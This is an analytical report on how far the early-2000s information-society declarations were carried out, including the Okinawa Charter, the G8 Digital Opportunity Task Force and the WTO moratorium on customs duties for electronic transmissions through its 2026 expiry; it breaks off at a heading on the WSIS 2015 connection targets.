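# The track record of early-2000s information society declarations, and what it implies for AI summit pledges

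## What the declarations were and how a promise is judged kept

Between 2000 and 2005, governments agreed a series of declarations on the "information society", their term for economies and public life that run on computers, telephones and the internet. A declaration here is a text in which governments at a summit state aims and make promises without taking on legal duties. The best known are the Okinawa Charter and the four documents of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The leaders of the G8 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued the charter in July 2000. WSIS was a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The main subject of these texts is the "digital divide", the gap between people and countries with access to digital networks and those without.

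In 2000 that gap affected most of humanity. Fewer than 400 million people, out of a little over six billion, used the internet, according to *Conclusions and way forward*, the last chapter of a 2014 review by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. One person in three had never made a phone call. Most online content was in English, which less than a tenth of the world spoke. The share of people online rose from just over 15 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). This growth is the main difficulty in judging the promises, because a government that promised wider access in 2000 was promising something already under way.

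### The texts in order

The earliest text came from the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which coordinates the UN's economic and development work. Ministers and heads of delegations met there from 5 to 7 July 2000 and wrote the *Ministerial declaration of the high-level segment* (UN Economic and Social Council, 2000) to put information and communication technologies (ICT) at the service of poorer countries. The Council adopted it without a vote (United Nations, 2000). The ministers mostly told others what they "should" do or called upon "the international community" to do it. Their only request with a date was for a progress report from the Secretary-General in 2001.

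On 21 July, as the G8 summit opened in Okinawa, the Council's president, Makarim Wibisono, forwarded the declaration to the host, Japan's Prime Minister Yoshiro Mori, according to a second United Nations (2000) press release. The G8 leaders cited the declaration the next day in their *Okinawa Charter on Global Information Society*. In the first half of the Charter, the eight governments set out how they meant to run their own digital economies, with competition, protection of intellectual property and light regulation. In the second half, they discussed developing countries and agreed to set up a Digital Opportunity Task Force.

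That September all UN member states adopted the Millennium Declaration, a much wider text on poverty, peace and development. In one line, they promised to ensure that the benefits of new technologies, especially ICT, "are available to all". The ITU review calls this probably the most important mention of ICT for development, but it has no deadline or measure. Information ministers from the Asia-Pacific region were slightly more exact when they met in Tokyo from 31 October to 2 November 2000. In the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Tokyo Declaration* (2000), they promised to do their best to give people in the region internet access by 2005, "to the extent possible".

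The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which Tunisia proposed at an ITU conference in 1998, was far larger. According to the ITU, its first phase met in Geneva from 10 to 12 December 2003 and its second in Tunis from 16 to 18 November 2005. The WSIS *Declaration of Principles* (2003) sets out a shared vision of a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" society, and the WSIS *Plan of Action* (2003) lists ten connection targets for 2015. Digital Watch's *Building the Information Society* (2003) reports that 175 countries adopted both texts. In Tunis, governments reaffirmed the Geneva vision in the Tunis Commitment and addressed the practical matters of financing, internet governance and follow-up in the WSIS *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005).

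The governments at Tunis also asked the UN General Assembly to review progress in 2015. It did so that December, in resolution 70/125. It held a second review in December 2025 and, on 17 December, adopted resolution 80/173, which reaffirmed all four WSIS texts. No government has formally withdrawn the promises, so it is still fair to ask whether they were kept.

The declarations reuse one another's wording. The Okinawa Charter says that "everyone, everywhere" should take part in the information society and that "no one should be excluded" from its benefits, and the Geneva Declaration repeats both phrases almost word for word. A count of promises across the whole series will therefore include some of them twice, and two copies of a promise are weaker evidence about how governments behave than two separate promises.

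### What "non-binding" means in practice

No parliament ratified any of these declarations. A country that ignores one breaks no treaty, and nobody can take it to court or fine it. University of Toronto researchers have graded G7 and G8 promises since 1996. Their handbook, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), describes the two groups as "informal, political, soft law" institutions. It still calls summit commitments "politically binding", meaning that leaders have staked their reputation on a public promise and will have to face one another again.

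The drafters often weakened the commitments further. The ten targets in the Geneva Plan of Action are "indicative" and "may serve as global references". Governments "may" take them into account when setting national targets, so a country that set none broke no promise. In Tunis, governments told UN agencies to carry out the follow-up within their existing budgets and said it should not require any new operational bodies.

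Such a text can still lead to action, chiefly by giving officials instructions with a specific task and deadline, as when governments ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a meeting by a certain month. Governments' promises to one another to promote, foster or encourage something don't require any particular person or office to act.

### Turning a text into countable promises

To grade a declaration, someone first has to decide how many promises it contains. Kokotsis, Kirton and Juricevic (2001), in *Commitments from the G7 Statement, Okinawa, July 21, 2000*, found 169 commitments in the Okinawa summit documents, 54 of them in the Charter. A commitment here is a specific statement that the signatories will do something or keep doing it. The 54 fall under the Charter's headings as follows.

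| Heading | Commitments | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | Lead government efforts on policy and regulation |
| Seizing digital opportunities | 14 | Competition, e-commerce, privacy, no customs duties on electronic transmissions |
| Bridging the digital divide | 11 | Affordable access, schools online, IT skills at home |
| The way forward | 7 | Create the task force and set its duties |
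| Policy, regulatory and network readiness | 6 | Priorities for the task force |
| Connectivity, access and lower cost | 7 | Priorities for the task force |
| Human capacity | 5 | Priorities for the task force |
| Global e-commerce networks | 3 | Priorities for the task force |

Half of the 54 concern the task force: six of the seven under "The way forward" and all 21 in the last four rows. The leaders introduced those 21 by saying that the task force would "look for ways to take concrete steps" on them, which is much weaker than promising that the steps would follow.

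The Charter's most precise clause, however, is about the task force, which had to "report its findings and activities" to the leaders' personal representatives "before our next meeting in Genoa". The clause names who must act, what they must produce and by when, so anyone could have checked it in the summer of 2001. In the section on the digital divide, by contrast, the governments promised to continue to "foster market conditions conducive to the provision of affordable communications services". All eight could claim to be doing this already, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove one of them wrong. Only two of the 54 promises have any date attached: the task force's report and the promise to go on "not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions" until ministers of the World Trade Organization reviewed the matter. The promise on duties requires no new action, but it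 is easy to check because a duty either exists or does not.

The total of 54 depends on the counting rule. Kokotsis and colleagues generally counted a main heading as one commitment and each item below it as another. When they rated the G7 and G8 communiqués, the summit's two main statements, they merged sub-items, which reduced their 109 commitments to 82. Juricevic's *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, a University of Toronto paper on debt and trade promises from 1996 to 1999, counts several measures that serve one goal as a single commitment. That rule would shorten the Charter's lists considerably.

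The 2026 manual is stricter in other ways. To count, a statement must be discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future, and binding on the members themselves. Statements using "will", "agree" or "continue to" usually pass, while those using "welcome" fail, as do general statements that a subject matters. Several of the 54 would probably fail this test, including the observation that protecting intellectual property is "vital" to innovation, so the figure is best read as a generous count of everything in the Charter that resembles a promise.

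### The compliance score and the ambition scale

The Toronto researchers give each country one of three marks for each commitment they examine. A mark of +1 means full or nearly full compliance, and -1 means complete or nearly complete failure. A 0 means that work is in progress or that something outside the executive's control, such as a vote in the legislature, blocked the attempt. Each assessment covers the time from one summit to the next, about a year.

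They average the marks across countries. In the manual's worked example seven members score +1, one scores 0 and one scores -1, for an average of +0.67. To turn this into a percentage they add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, which gives 83.5 per cent. An average of zero becomes 50 per cent, so a group of countries that had merely started work on everything would get 50. Older tables may not use this formula. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Compliance Assessments, Overall and by Issue, 1996-2002* (2003) prints the raw average as a percentage. Its +81.4 per cent for the year after Okinawa would be about 91 per cent under the present formula.

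Around 2000, a government could earn the full mark of +1 by funding something that later failed. Juricevic describes five steps that graders used at the time: an official repeats the promise in public, the government reviews it internally, assigns money, starts or changes a programme, and substantially reaches the goal. A government that got no further than the first step scored -1. In principle +1 required the last three steps, but a budget allocation by itself "almost always" earned it.

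The ambition scale measures the promise itself. Kokotsis and colleagues asked six yes-or-no questions about each commitment and gave a point for each yes. Three concern ambition, asking whether the commitment names a goal, the measures to reach it, and a target date. The other three concern significance, asking whether it is timely, new to the summits, and appropriate in scope. They tried the scale out on the G7 and G8 communiqués, where the average was 2.67 out of 6, but never applied it to the Charter.

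The G8 communiqué contains three commitments on information technology. The general aim of spreading the benefits of IT scored 2, the pledge to pursue "the aims and ambitions" of the Charter scored 3, and the creation of the task force scored 5. The pledge covering the Charter's 54 commitments therefore scored well below the creation of a single body that was to work on half of them. The G8 later received a perfect compliance score for creating the task force. The total can mislead, though, because the scale labels a 3 "High Ambition, No Significance", yet the pledge to pursue the Charter reached 3 with a point for timeliness and none for a target date.

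The authors warned that their method tends to produce "systematic overstatement" of both ambition and compliance. They blamed measurement error and simultaneity bias, which occurs when cause runs in both directions. A promise may lead a government to act, but leaders may also promise what their governments were about to do anyway.

Adjusting scores can also distort the results. In 2026 the Global Governance Program proposed a simpler test of ambition, which asks whether members promise to do more than before. Its manual reports that, at the interim stage, ambitious commitments from the 2025 G7 summit averaged 78 per cent compliance and unambitious ones only 35. But the researchers had halved the second figure, as their formula for adjusting scores requires. The unadjusted average must have been about 70 per cent, since otherwise the overall average could not have been 75, as they also report.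 The gap in compliance was therefore about eight points, while the manual's figures imply more than forty.

### Outputs, outcomes and the counterfactual

An output is something the signatories produce themselves, such as a task force or a report. An outcome is a change in the world, such as half of humanity getting online. Governments control their outputs almost entirely, but outcomes also depend on phone companies, engineers, prices and incomes, so a government can work hard and still miss an outcome, or do nothing and see it happen anyway.

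Over two decades, a promise counts as implemented if the signatories did what they said, partly implemented if they did only some of it or only some of them did it, ignored if nothing identifiable followed, and reversed if they kept it for a time and then abandoned it. A one-year score does not capture reversals, because a country that earned +1 in 2001 keeps that score even if it dropped the policy in 2010.

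None of the four verdicts shows whether the declaration mattered, because a government can fully implement a promise that changed nothing. Judging the declaration's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which the Toronto scores leave out by design. Under the 2026 manual, a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as compliant, because the researchers do not require strict causality. A member that had done everything before the summit gets full marks as long as it does not backtrack.

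To judge whether a declaration affected an outcome, one can look at the trend before it and at countries that stayed outside it. Nearly every country took part in WSIS, so the evidence there is mostly the earlier trend. For an output, one can ask whether officials cited the declaration when they acted, and whether anyone else was preparing the same thing. For example, in April 2000, three months before the G8 leaders announced their ICT task force at Okinawa, a panel of experts proposed that the United Nations create one. Two weeks before the G8 announcement, the UN Economic and Social Council asked a working group to consider the idea.

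## The G8's Digital Opportunity Task Force, 2000 to 2002

The G8 leaders promised the task force in paragraph 18 of the Okinawa Charter, and it soon became known as the DOT Force. Its report was due before the Genoa summit of July 2001.

The World Economic Forum had already started a task force on the digital divide at its 2000 meeting in Davos. Drake (2000) wrote up its proposals in *From the Global Digital Divide to the Global Digital Opportunity*, and the Forum submitted them to the G8 three days before the leaders issued the Charter. Jeffrey Hart's *The G8 and the Governance of Cyberspace* explains the G8's interest as a response to the anti-globalisation movement. Protesters had gathered in large numbers in Seattle in 1999, and the Japanese hosts wanted to offer poorer countries more than debt relief at Okinawa.

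### The members and their plan

Of the task force's 43 members, 17 came from governments, 11 from companies and business networks, 8 from non-profit organisations and 7 from international bodies such as the World Bank and the ITU. Each G8 country had one government official, one company and one non-profit as members, so the eight countries held 24 of the 43 seats. Officials from developing countries also took part, and the World Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) jointly ran the secretariat.

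Members first met in Tokyo on 27 and 28 November 2000. According to the secretariat's summary (DOT Force, 2000), they agreed that the outcome "should not simply be a report but a substantial strategy" with political commitment and resources behind it. They met again in Cape Town in March 2001 and in Siena in April. In between, they held five informal consultations, in Dubai, Berlin, Davos, Cairo and Naples. They planned to hold most of these at conferences already scheduled, to save time and money.

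The report came out on 11 May 2001, two months ahead of Genoa. In the DOT Force's *Digital Opportunities for All* (2001), members proposed a "Genoa Plan of Action" with nine points:

- national digital strategies for developing countries
- better and cheaper connections
- education and skills
- support for entrepreneurs
- a voice for poorer countries in international decisions about the internet
- special help for the least developed countries
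- health care, above all against HIV/AIDS
- content and software in local languages
- a larger place for ICT in aid programmes

Under each point the members listed several actions, most of which called on unnamed parties to "support", "promote" or "encourage" something. For instance, they asked companies to let skilled employees spend some of their working time training people in developing countries. Only one action had a deadline. Within six months of the Genoa summit, the interested parties were to settle the structure and membership of an International eDevelopment Resource Network, a pool of experts whom governments could consult when writing a digital strategy. The plan did not state any amount of funding.

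In their communiqué at Genoa, the G8 leaders endorsed the report and the plan, declared that the task force had "successfully fulfilled the Okinawa mandate", and promised to review progress a year later. On carrying out the plan, however, they undertook only to "continue to support the process". IT World Canada's *G8 leaders endorse digital divide action plan* pointed out at the time that they set no concrete goals. Canada, which would host the next summit, agreed to lead the follow-up, and its prime minister, Jean Chrétien, promised to make it a priority (Government of Canada's *Canada Welcomes DOT Force Report* (2001)). Zoë Baird, a task force member and president of the Markle Foundation in New York, told reporters that the US government had pledged $100 million towards the work, according to a news story that Gurstein (2001) reposted to a mailing list.

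### What the perfect score measured

Two weeks before the Genoa summit, the G8 Research Group's *G8 Compliance Report* (2001) gave all eight countries +1, the full mark, for the promise to set up the task force and have it report. As evidence, it lists the three full meetings and the five consultations, followed by a short entry for each country. (The list misdates the Tokyo meeting to November 2001, four months after the compliance report.) Russia had set up a website, and Britain had set up a website and held a meeting with companies. Germany's entry is a workshop at Bonn University, and Italy's is a national consultation that officials were still organising. The only entry for the United States is an online consultation by the Markle Foundation, a private body.

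In another version of the assessment, the researchers, now called the G7 Research Group, counted attending meetings and commenting on drafts as part of compliance. A country could hardly have failed by that standard, and every member had done both. The score is still correct, since the leaders had promised a task force and a report and delivered both. Jason Wong, who compiled the evidence, gave the G8 an A for the same reason (Wong, in *From Okinawa 2000 to Genoa 2001*).

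The researchers also wrote that the commitment focused on better regulation, cheaper access, skills, and participation in electronic commerce. None of the evidence concerns these aims. Nobody checked whether a connection in Senegal had become cheaper or whether a G8 country had paid for anything, and after less than a year there would have been little to find. The +1 therefore reflects only that eight governments could convene a committee and have it finish a document on time. That is useful to know, because governments often miss easier deadlines, but it doesn't show whether they will act on the committee's recommendations.

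### The 2002 report card and the money behind it

After Genoa the members and their partners formed seven teams to turn the plan into projects, with Canada coordinating. In June 2002 the DOT Force described the results in a "report card", *Digital Opportunities for All*. Its chair, the Canadian official Peter Harder, wrote that the teams had produced "more than 20 major bilateral and multilateral initiatives" with almost 100 organisations in over 30 countries. The report card's descriptions of individual projects are more modest, and several of the projects had not yet started.

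| Project | Purpose | Stage in June 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| International eDevelopment Resource Network | Expert advice on national digital strategies | Framework and first partners in place |
| Global Digital Opportunity Initiative | Free expertise for a dozen countries, from UNDP and the Markle Foundation | Launched in February; Bolivia and Mozambique first |
| E-Government for Development | Online public administration, led by Italy | Work starting in five countries |
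| ADEN | Public internet access points in French-speaking Africa | A US$6.5 million French project |
| Open Knowledge Network | Exchange of locally written content between poorer regions | Proposal, after a pilot in Indian villages |
| DOT Force Entrepreneurial Network | Cheap finance and advice for small firms | Proposal |

ADEN is the only project on the card with a stated cost. The Entrepreneurial Network's backers asked the G8 governments for US$32 million, as Hart reports, and received C$10 million (about US$6.6 million), roughly a fifth of the request, all of it from Canada. That money came from the C$500 million Canada Fund for Africa, which Canada had announced in December 2001 to support a development plan drawn up by African governments, so it was not new money for the digital divide. The $100 million that Baird reported from Washington does not appear on the card.

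Before the Okinawa summit, the Japanese government raised the prospect of US$15 billion or more for ICT in developing countries. In 2004 Hart emailed 68 people who had taken part in the DOT Force, and 21 replied. Hart reports in *The Digital Opportunities Task Force* (2005) that one of them, from private industry, believed the money had never really arrived, while another had heard that Bangladesh had managed to obtain some. The Okinawa Charter contains no figure, so compliance researchers had none to check.

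The G7 Research Group's *From Genoa 2001 to Kananaskis 2002* awarded the G8 another A in July 2002. It drew almost entirely on the report card, and many of the achievements it listed were things the task force had "proposed". It credited the task force, which had just closed, with having "begun the work of concrete implementation".

### From the G8 to the United Nations

The members ended the DOT Force with the report card, and the G8 leaders gave the subject one sentence in the chair's summary when they met at Kananaskis, Canada, that June. They reviewed the Genoa plan and welcomed its projects, mentioning in particular a model for more efficient public administration. Most of the meeting was about terrorism, the economy and Africa, and the leaders committed to raise up to US$20 billion over ten years to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had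 changed their priorities, and Hart's respondents gave other reasons: a slump in the technology industry, a new and less enthusiastic US administration, and a rival body at the United Nations.

That rival was the UN ICT Task Force, which the Secretary-General had set up in November 2001 along the lines the UN's expert panel had proposed the year before. The DOT Force named it the new focal point for its agenda, while the project teams were to carry on as an informal network. In May 2003 GLOCOM, a Japanese research centre that had belonged to it, asked the drafters of the World Summit on the Information Society to support the network (WSIS's *Observers' contributions received by 31 May 2003* (2003)). A year later one of Hart's respondents wrote that the group had largely fallen apart and its members no longer communicated, except perhaps within individual projects.

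The UN ICT Task Force also reported progress. Its first annual report (UN ICT Task Force, 2003) described a worldwide set of working groups and regional branches and "a number of important deliverables". According to a 2006 copy of its Wikipedia article, the UN set the task force up for three years, extended it by one so that it could take part in the Tunis summit, and closed it on 31 December 2005. The Global Alliance for ICT and Development succeeded it, and the UN published the Alliance's early history in Celik (2007), *Foundations of the Global Alliance for ICT and Development*. In December 2010 the Alliance held its fifth annual forum in Abu Dhabi, on the theme "Moving from Advocacy to Action". eGov's *Forum gets in action frame* (2011) reported that participants agreed the discussions were largely complete and they could now start carrying out plans, ten years after the DOT Force had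 set out in Tokyo to produce more than a report. The Alliance seems to have faded from view soon after the forum.

### Which projects lasted

The expert network was the one item with a deadline: its structure should have been settled by January 2002. It started late and under another name. On 11 December 2003, during the Geneva summit, Canada, Ireland, the UN ICT Task Force and the UN Economic Commission for Africa launched the Global e-Policy Resource Network (ePol-NET) to help countries write digital strategies (United Nations' *International Partners Launch 'Global e-Policy Resource Network'* (2003)). The UN's trade and development agency joined in June 2004 (UNCTAD (2004)), and at a meeting that year the UN ICT Task Force (2004) traced the network back to the DOT Force. There is little evidence of what it did after that.

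The Entrepreneurial Network is the clearest survivor. It became a non-profit organisation called Enablis, with money from Canada and support from the consultancy Accenture, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard and Telesystem, a Canadian investment company whose chairman, Charles Sirois, led Enablis (Enablis' *Our Founding Partners*). By its 2009 financial year it had 743 member entrepreneurs and branches in South Africa, Mozambique, Tanzania and Kenya. A yearly survey of members put the jobs created since 2005 at 5,029 (Enablis' *Expansion in all directions* (2009)). An evaluation of its work in Senegal, available from the philanthropic organisation Porticus, gives a total of more than 2,500 entrepreneurs and 20,000 jobs by 2015. Enablis was still running projects there in 2017, so it passed both the five-year and the ten-year mark. The job figures are hard to credit entirely to Enablis, because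 it chose entrepreneurs with high growth potential, and many of them would have hired people anyway.

### Participants and outsiders

Most of the 21 people who answered Hart were pleased with the DOT Force. They praised its reports and, above all, its inclusion of companies and non-profits alongside governments. One credited it with the private-sector seats on the UN ICT Task Force. Respondents were more cautious about its lasting effects, and one doubted that any single project had mattered much. The most critical, from private industry, would rather have done a few real projects for real people than written policy papers. Two-thirds of those Hart asked did not reply, and they may well have included people who felt they had wasted two years.

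Hart's judgement was close to the participants'. He wrote that the DOT Force did well by the usual measures of summit success because it "generated lots of paper", drew many people to its meetings and won some money. He considered the mixed membership its main achievement and thought it was too early to judge the projects.

People further from the process were less positive. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, called the results of the Genoa summit as a whole "deceptively inadequate, with few breakthroughs of substance". The most thorough official evaluation came a decade later from CIDA, the Canadian aid agency whose fund had paid for Enablis. *Canada Fund for Africa* (2011) found that the fund's ICT projects had achieved their aims to a "partial to major" extent, but this mildly favourable finding rests on little evidence. The report warned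 that the fund's projects had started without baseline data, that few had measured outcomes in numbers, and that many had closed before anyone could interview the staff.

### Two verdicts

The G8 implemented the output part of its pledge. It created the task force within months, and the task force reported on time. A similar body would probably have appeared without the Charter, since the UN had its own task force running by November 2001. The G8 brought the work forward by about a year and gave the UN an example of how to include companies and non-profits as members. Several officials told Hart that the DOT Force had let them design aid programmes they valued, which is the best evidence that it changed what governments did.

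The G8's commitments were partly implemented at best. The leaders wanted concrete steps towards cheaper connections, better skills and more online trade in developing countries. A few countries, notably France, Italy and Canada, took small steps, and then the G8 turned to other things. At the time of Genoa, a World Bank official said the Bank was already investing about $1.5 billion a year in information infrastructure and related projects (Diverse's *G8 Passes International Digital Divide Plan*). ADEN and Canada's grant to Enablis together come to about $13 million. Even with the whole American pledge, the total would be less than a tenth of the Bank's annual investment. Internet use in poorer countries grew quickly afterwards, but projects of this size cannot have contributed much.

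## The promise not to tax electronic transmissions at the border

Apart from the task force's report, the only promise in the Okinawa Charter with a date attached was about customs duties, which are taxes on imports. The G8 leaders promised to continue not charging them on electronic transmissions, such as films, programs or books downloaded from abroad, "pending the review at the next WTO Ministerial Conference". The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets the rules of international trade for its members, now 166, whose ministers meet about every two years. The ministers had adopted the same promise in 1998, and it lasted, with interruptions, until March 2026.

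### A temporary ban without a definition

On 20 May 1998, in the WTO's *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce*, ministers said that members would "continue their current practice" of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions. Trade officials call this the e-commerce moratorium. The ministers also asked the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, for a work programme on electronic commerce. They would review the declaration at their next conference and decide "by consensus" whether to extend it, so any member could block an extension.

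Delegations let the promise through on the understanding that it was political and not legally binding, according to Raghavan in *WTO decision on time-bound, limited "no-tax" on electronic commerce*. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that no member could have brought a WTO case against another merely for breaking it.

The ministers never defined "electronic transmissions", and members later disagreed about what they had promised. Indonesia argued that the ban covered only the signal carrying a download, so it could still tax the content, such as an American film. Some trade specialists read the ban as covering products that used to arrive in physical form, such as films, books and software, but not services. Japan, the European Union and others applied it to everything sent electronically, since the signal has almost no value without its content. Indonesia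 went furthest in acting on its reading. In 2018 it created a customs category for software and other digital goods, but set the duty at zero.

### Whether the ban was in force at Okinawa

The ministers next met in Seattle in late 1999, and the conference collapsed without a declaration. The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, counts two gaps in the ban in *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024). The first ran from 4 December 1999 to 13 November 2001, and the second from 15 September 2003, after a failed conference in Cancún, to 31 July 2004. Some accounts treat the ban as unbroken. In 2022, business associations warned that letting it expire would be an "unprecedented termination" (Keidanren, *Global Industry Statement on the WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties*).

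WTO documents support the South Centre's account. The 1998 declaration required a decision to extend the ban, and ministers made none in Seattle. On 17 December 1999, the General Council postponed until the new year its decision on how to handle Seattle's unfinished business (WTO, 1999). Ministers did not renew the ban until they met in Doha in November 2001. Jose calls that renewal retrospective, but it would have needed to be retrospective only if the ban had lapsed.

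The United States disputed this at the General Council on 17 July 2000, five days before the G8 leaders issued their Charter. Raghavan (2000), in *E-Com Work Programme to Resume at WTO*, reported that the Americans considered the ban still in force as a political commitment. India, Pakistan and several other developing countries answered that it had run only until Seattle. The Council's chair, Kåre Bryn of Norway, noted the disagreement and proposed that members resume their work on e-commerce without settling the question. The WTO's newsletter, WTO (2000), reports the resumption but does not mention the ban. The ban had lapsed under the 1998 text, although no WTO body ever ruled that it had.

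The G8 leaders therefore made their promise after the WTO's had lapsed, 16 months before Doha renewed it. Their wording suited the American position. They wrote of continuing a "practice" and of a review still to come, as though Seattle had changed nothing. Their promise also included Russia, which did not join the WTO until 2012.

### From routine renewal to bargaining chip

Including Seattle, twelve ministerial conferences had to decide whether to renew the ban, and nine of them did.

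| Conference | Result |
|---|---|
| Seattle, 1999 | No decision; the ban lapsed |
| Doha, 2001 | Renewed |
| Cancún, 2003 | No decision; the ban lapsed until the General Council renewed it in mid-2004 |
| Six conferences, 2005 to 2017 | Renewed each time |
| Geneva, 2022 | Renewed, to end by 31 March 2024 unless members extended it |
| Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Renewed, to end at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first |
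| Yaoundé, 2026 | No agreement; the ban expired |

The early renewals caused little argument, and the ban lapsed at Seattle and Cancún because of disputes over other subjects. Members still linked the ban to other issues. In 2000 the United States tried to make further work on e-commerce depend on a decision about the ban. In 2009 members extended it together with a second moratorium, which shielded countries from certain complaints about intellectual property, as New (2009) reported in *WTO To Extend Moratorium On Non-Violation Cases, E-Commerce Taxes*.

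The promise mattered more as digital trade grew. *E-Commerce Moratorium at WTO*, a paper by Lohani, Kumar and Mishra from an Indian think tank, reports that world exports of digitally delivered services rose from just over $1 trillion in 2005 to nearly $4.8 trillion in 2024. Rich countries make more than three-quarters of these sales. The promise had cost poorer countries almost nothing in 1998, but it now seemed to them to favour foreign companies.

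In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block the renewal and gave way only in the last days of the conference. In return they got the ban's first fixed end date and a promise of closer study of its effects. Two years later, in Abu Dhabi, Brazil joined the opponents, while 58 members asked for another extension. Ministers agreed minutes before the closing session. The opponents won more discussion of what the ban cost poorer countries and a mention of "digital industrialization", a term African countries had promoted since 2017. They also got a stricter end date, with no mention of a further extension.

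### How much money was at stake

The opponents' best-known figure comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. The South Centre reports that UNCTAD estimated ending the ban could bring governments more than $10 billion in revenue, 95 per cent of it going to developing countries. Poorer countries rely more on customs duties than rich ones do, and they lose revenue whenever an untaxed download replaces a taxed disc or book.

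Supporters answer that the sums are small beside government budgets, and Lohani and colleagues cite an estimate of less than 0.33 per cent of government revenue on average. For a government that raises $30 billion a year, that would be at most about $100 million. An OECD paper, *Electronic transmissions and international trade*, adds that duties are an unstable source of income and that domestic consumers pay most of the cost. Many of the ban's defenders would rather governments taxed the use of digital services, whether the seller is foreign or domestic.

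Both estimates could be right, since one is a worldwide total and the other a share of each budget. Neither has been tested, because no government has collected such duties. The result also depends on the scope of the ban, which is undefined. A duty on downloaded films would raise far less than one on every digital service. The South Centre, which wants poorer countries to keep the option of charging these duties, concedes that after more than two decades it is still unclear how much trade the ban covers.

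India and South Africa told the WTO that, besides revenue, "policy space" mattered, meaning the freedom to shelter young domestic companies from foreign competitors. Rich governments can help such companies with subsidies, while poorer ones often have little besides duties. Critics reply that only countries with large markets could build successful digital industries this way. To charge duties, customs officers would also have to work out what a download is worth, where it came from and when it was "imported". Jose thinks these difficulties probably discouraged governments more than the ban did. The two gaps support this view, because no WTO member introduced duties during either, though together they lasted nearly three years.

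### The end in Yaoundé

When ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026, the United States and its partners proposed a permanent ban that explicitly covered content. Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries each proposed renewing the existing ban until the next conference, as before. The United States then lowered its demand to an extension until the end of 2030, with a review after four years. India and South Africa stopped insisting that the ban expire, and India accepted the 2030 date. *WTO E-commerce Moratorium*, from the Indian research institute ICRIER, calls this a major shift.

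Brazil and Turkey held out for two years. On 30 March, hours after the conference ended, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced that the two countries had blocked an agreement among the other 164 members. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), USTR said they "would rather let it lapse after 28 years than do the right thing". The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls the expiry the conference's most consequential outcome.

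The American account is accurate about who objected, but it makes it sound as if they opposed the ban itself. In its own draft, Brazil had asked for the ban to continue and for deeper discussion of its effects. Those who favoured a short extension wanted room to reassess the ban, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *WTO Ministerial*. Turkey had earlier worried that a permanent ban would open its market to foreign digital services further than it had agreed. In its statement, the USTR complained that the WTO could not extend the ban "for longer than two years", which implies that a two-year extension was available. The Americans could have saved the ban by accepting the shorter term, as could Brazil and Turkey by accepting the longer one. The conference chair said that members had come "very close" and had run out of time.

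In May Turkey announced that it would no longer block the chair's proposed text. That left Brazil alone in insisting on two years, according to *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which is critical of the American position. Members still had not revived the ban when the General Council met in October.

### Smaller groups keep the ban

On 28 March, while the ministers were still negotiating, a group of members agreed to bring an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force among themselves. The Jakarta Post's *WTO members try to close gap between US, India* (2026) counted 66 of them, and later reports give 67, about 40 per cent of the membership. The agreement grew out of talks that 71 members had launched in 2017. Its parties promise not to charge one another customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content, and expect the promise to be permanent.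 The United States did not join.

The members disagree about whether this is a WTO agreement. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which India has twice blocked. The participants adopted "interim arrangements" instead and asked the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives each country's formal acceptance. In July India and Pakistan asked on whose authority she had agreed, and the United States and Brazil joined in. The Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objected to the use of WTO staff and offices for a text the membership had not approved, not to the agreement's content. Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed it and WTO rules did not forbid it.

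The participants sent written answers to India's questions on 24 September, but the General Council meeting on 5 and 6 October settled nothing. The United States again criticised Okonjo-Iweala, while the European Union defended the decision, according to the Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

Meanwhile, the United States had started its own group. From 8 May, it and 18 other members promised one another not to charge the duties, with no end date (Digital Watch Observatory's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*). By 1 September the group had 25 participants, counting the European Union as one. It covers six of the eight governments that signed the Okinawa Charter: the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, plus France, Germany and Italy through the EU. Canada and Russia are not in it. The United States has also been including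 similar promises in its tariff deals, and Indonesia has agreed to abolish the customs category it created in 2018.

Any member outside these arrangements may now impose duties. Four months after the expiry, Jose named no country that had done so and expected the practical obstacles to hold governments back for some time.

### The verdict

The G8 implemented the Okinawa clause. All eight countries kept electronic transmissions duty-free until the next ministerial conference, as their leaders had promised. WTO members reversed their wider promise, keeping it for most of 28 years and then letting it go, though so far they have not started charging duties. The Charter probably made no difference to either result, because the United States was already pressing for duty-free downloads and countries that had promised nothing at Okinawa charged no duties either.

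Renewal by consensus helped the ban last but also made it easy to end. Governments that would have refused a permanent ban repeatedly accepted two more years of one while they had little to lose by it. But the ban lapsed whenever members failed to renew it, so a dispute about farming could end it as easily as one about downloads. Three of the twelve conferences ended without a renewal. In Yaoundé, an attempt to secure a longer ban led members to lose the short one they already had. If the ban had continued until every member agreed to end it, Brazil and Turkey could not have stopped it in 2026, and the collapse at Seattle would not have stopped it either. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that the Tunis summit created, also depended on periodic renewals.

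## The ten connection targets for 2015

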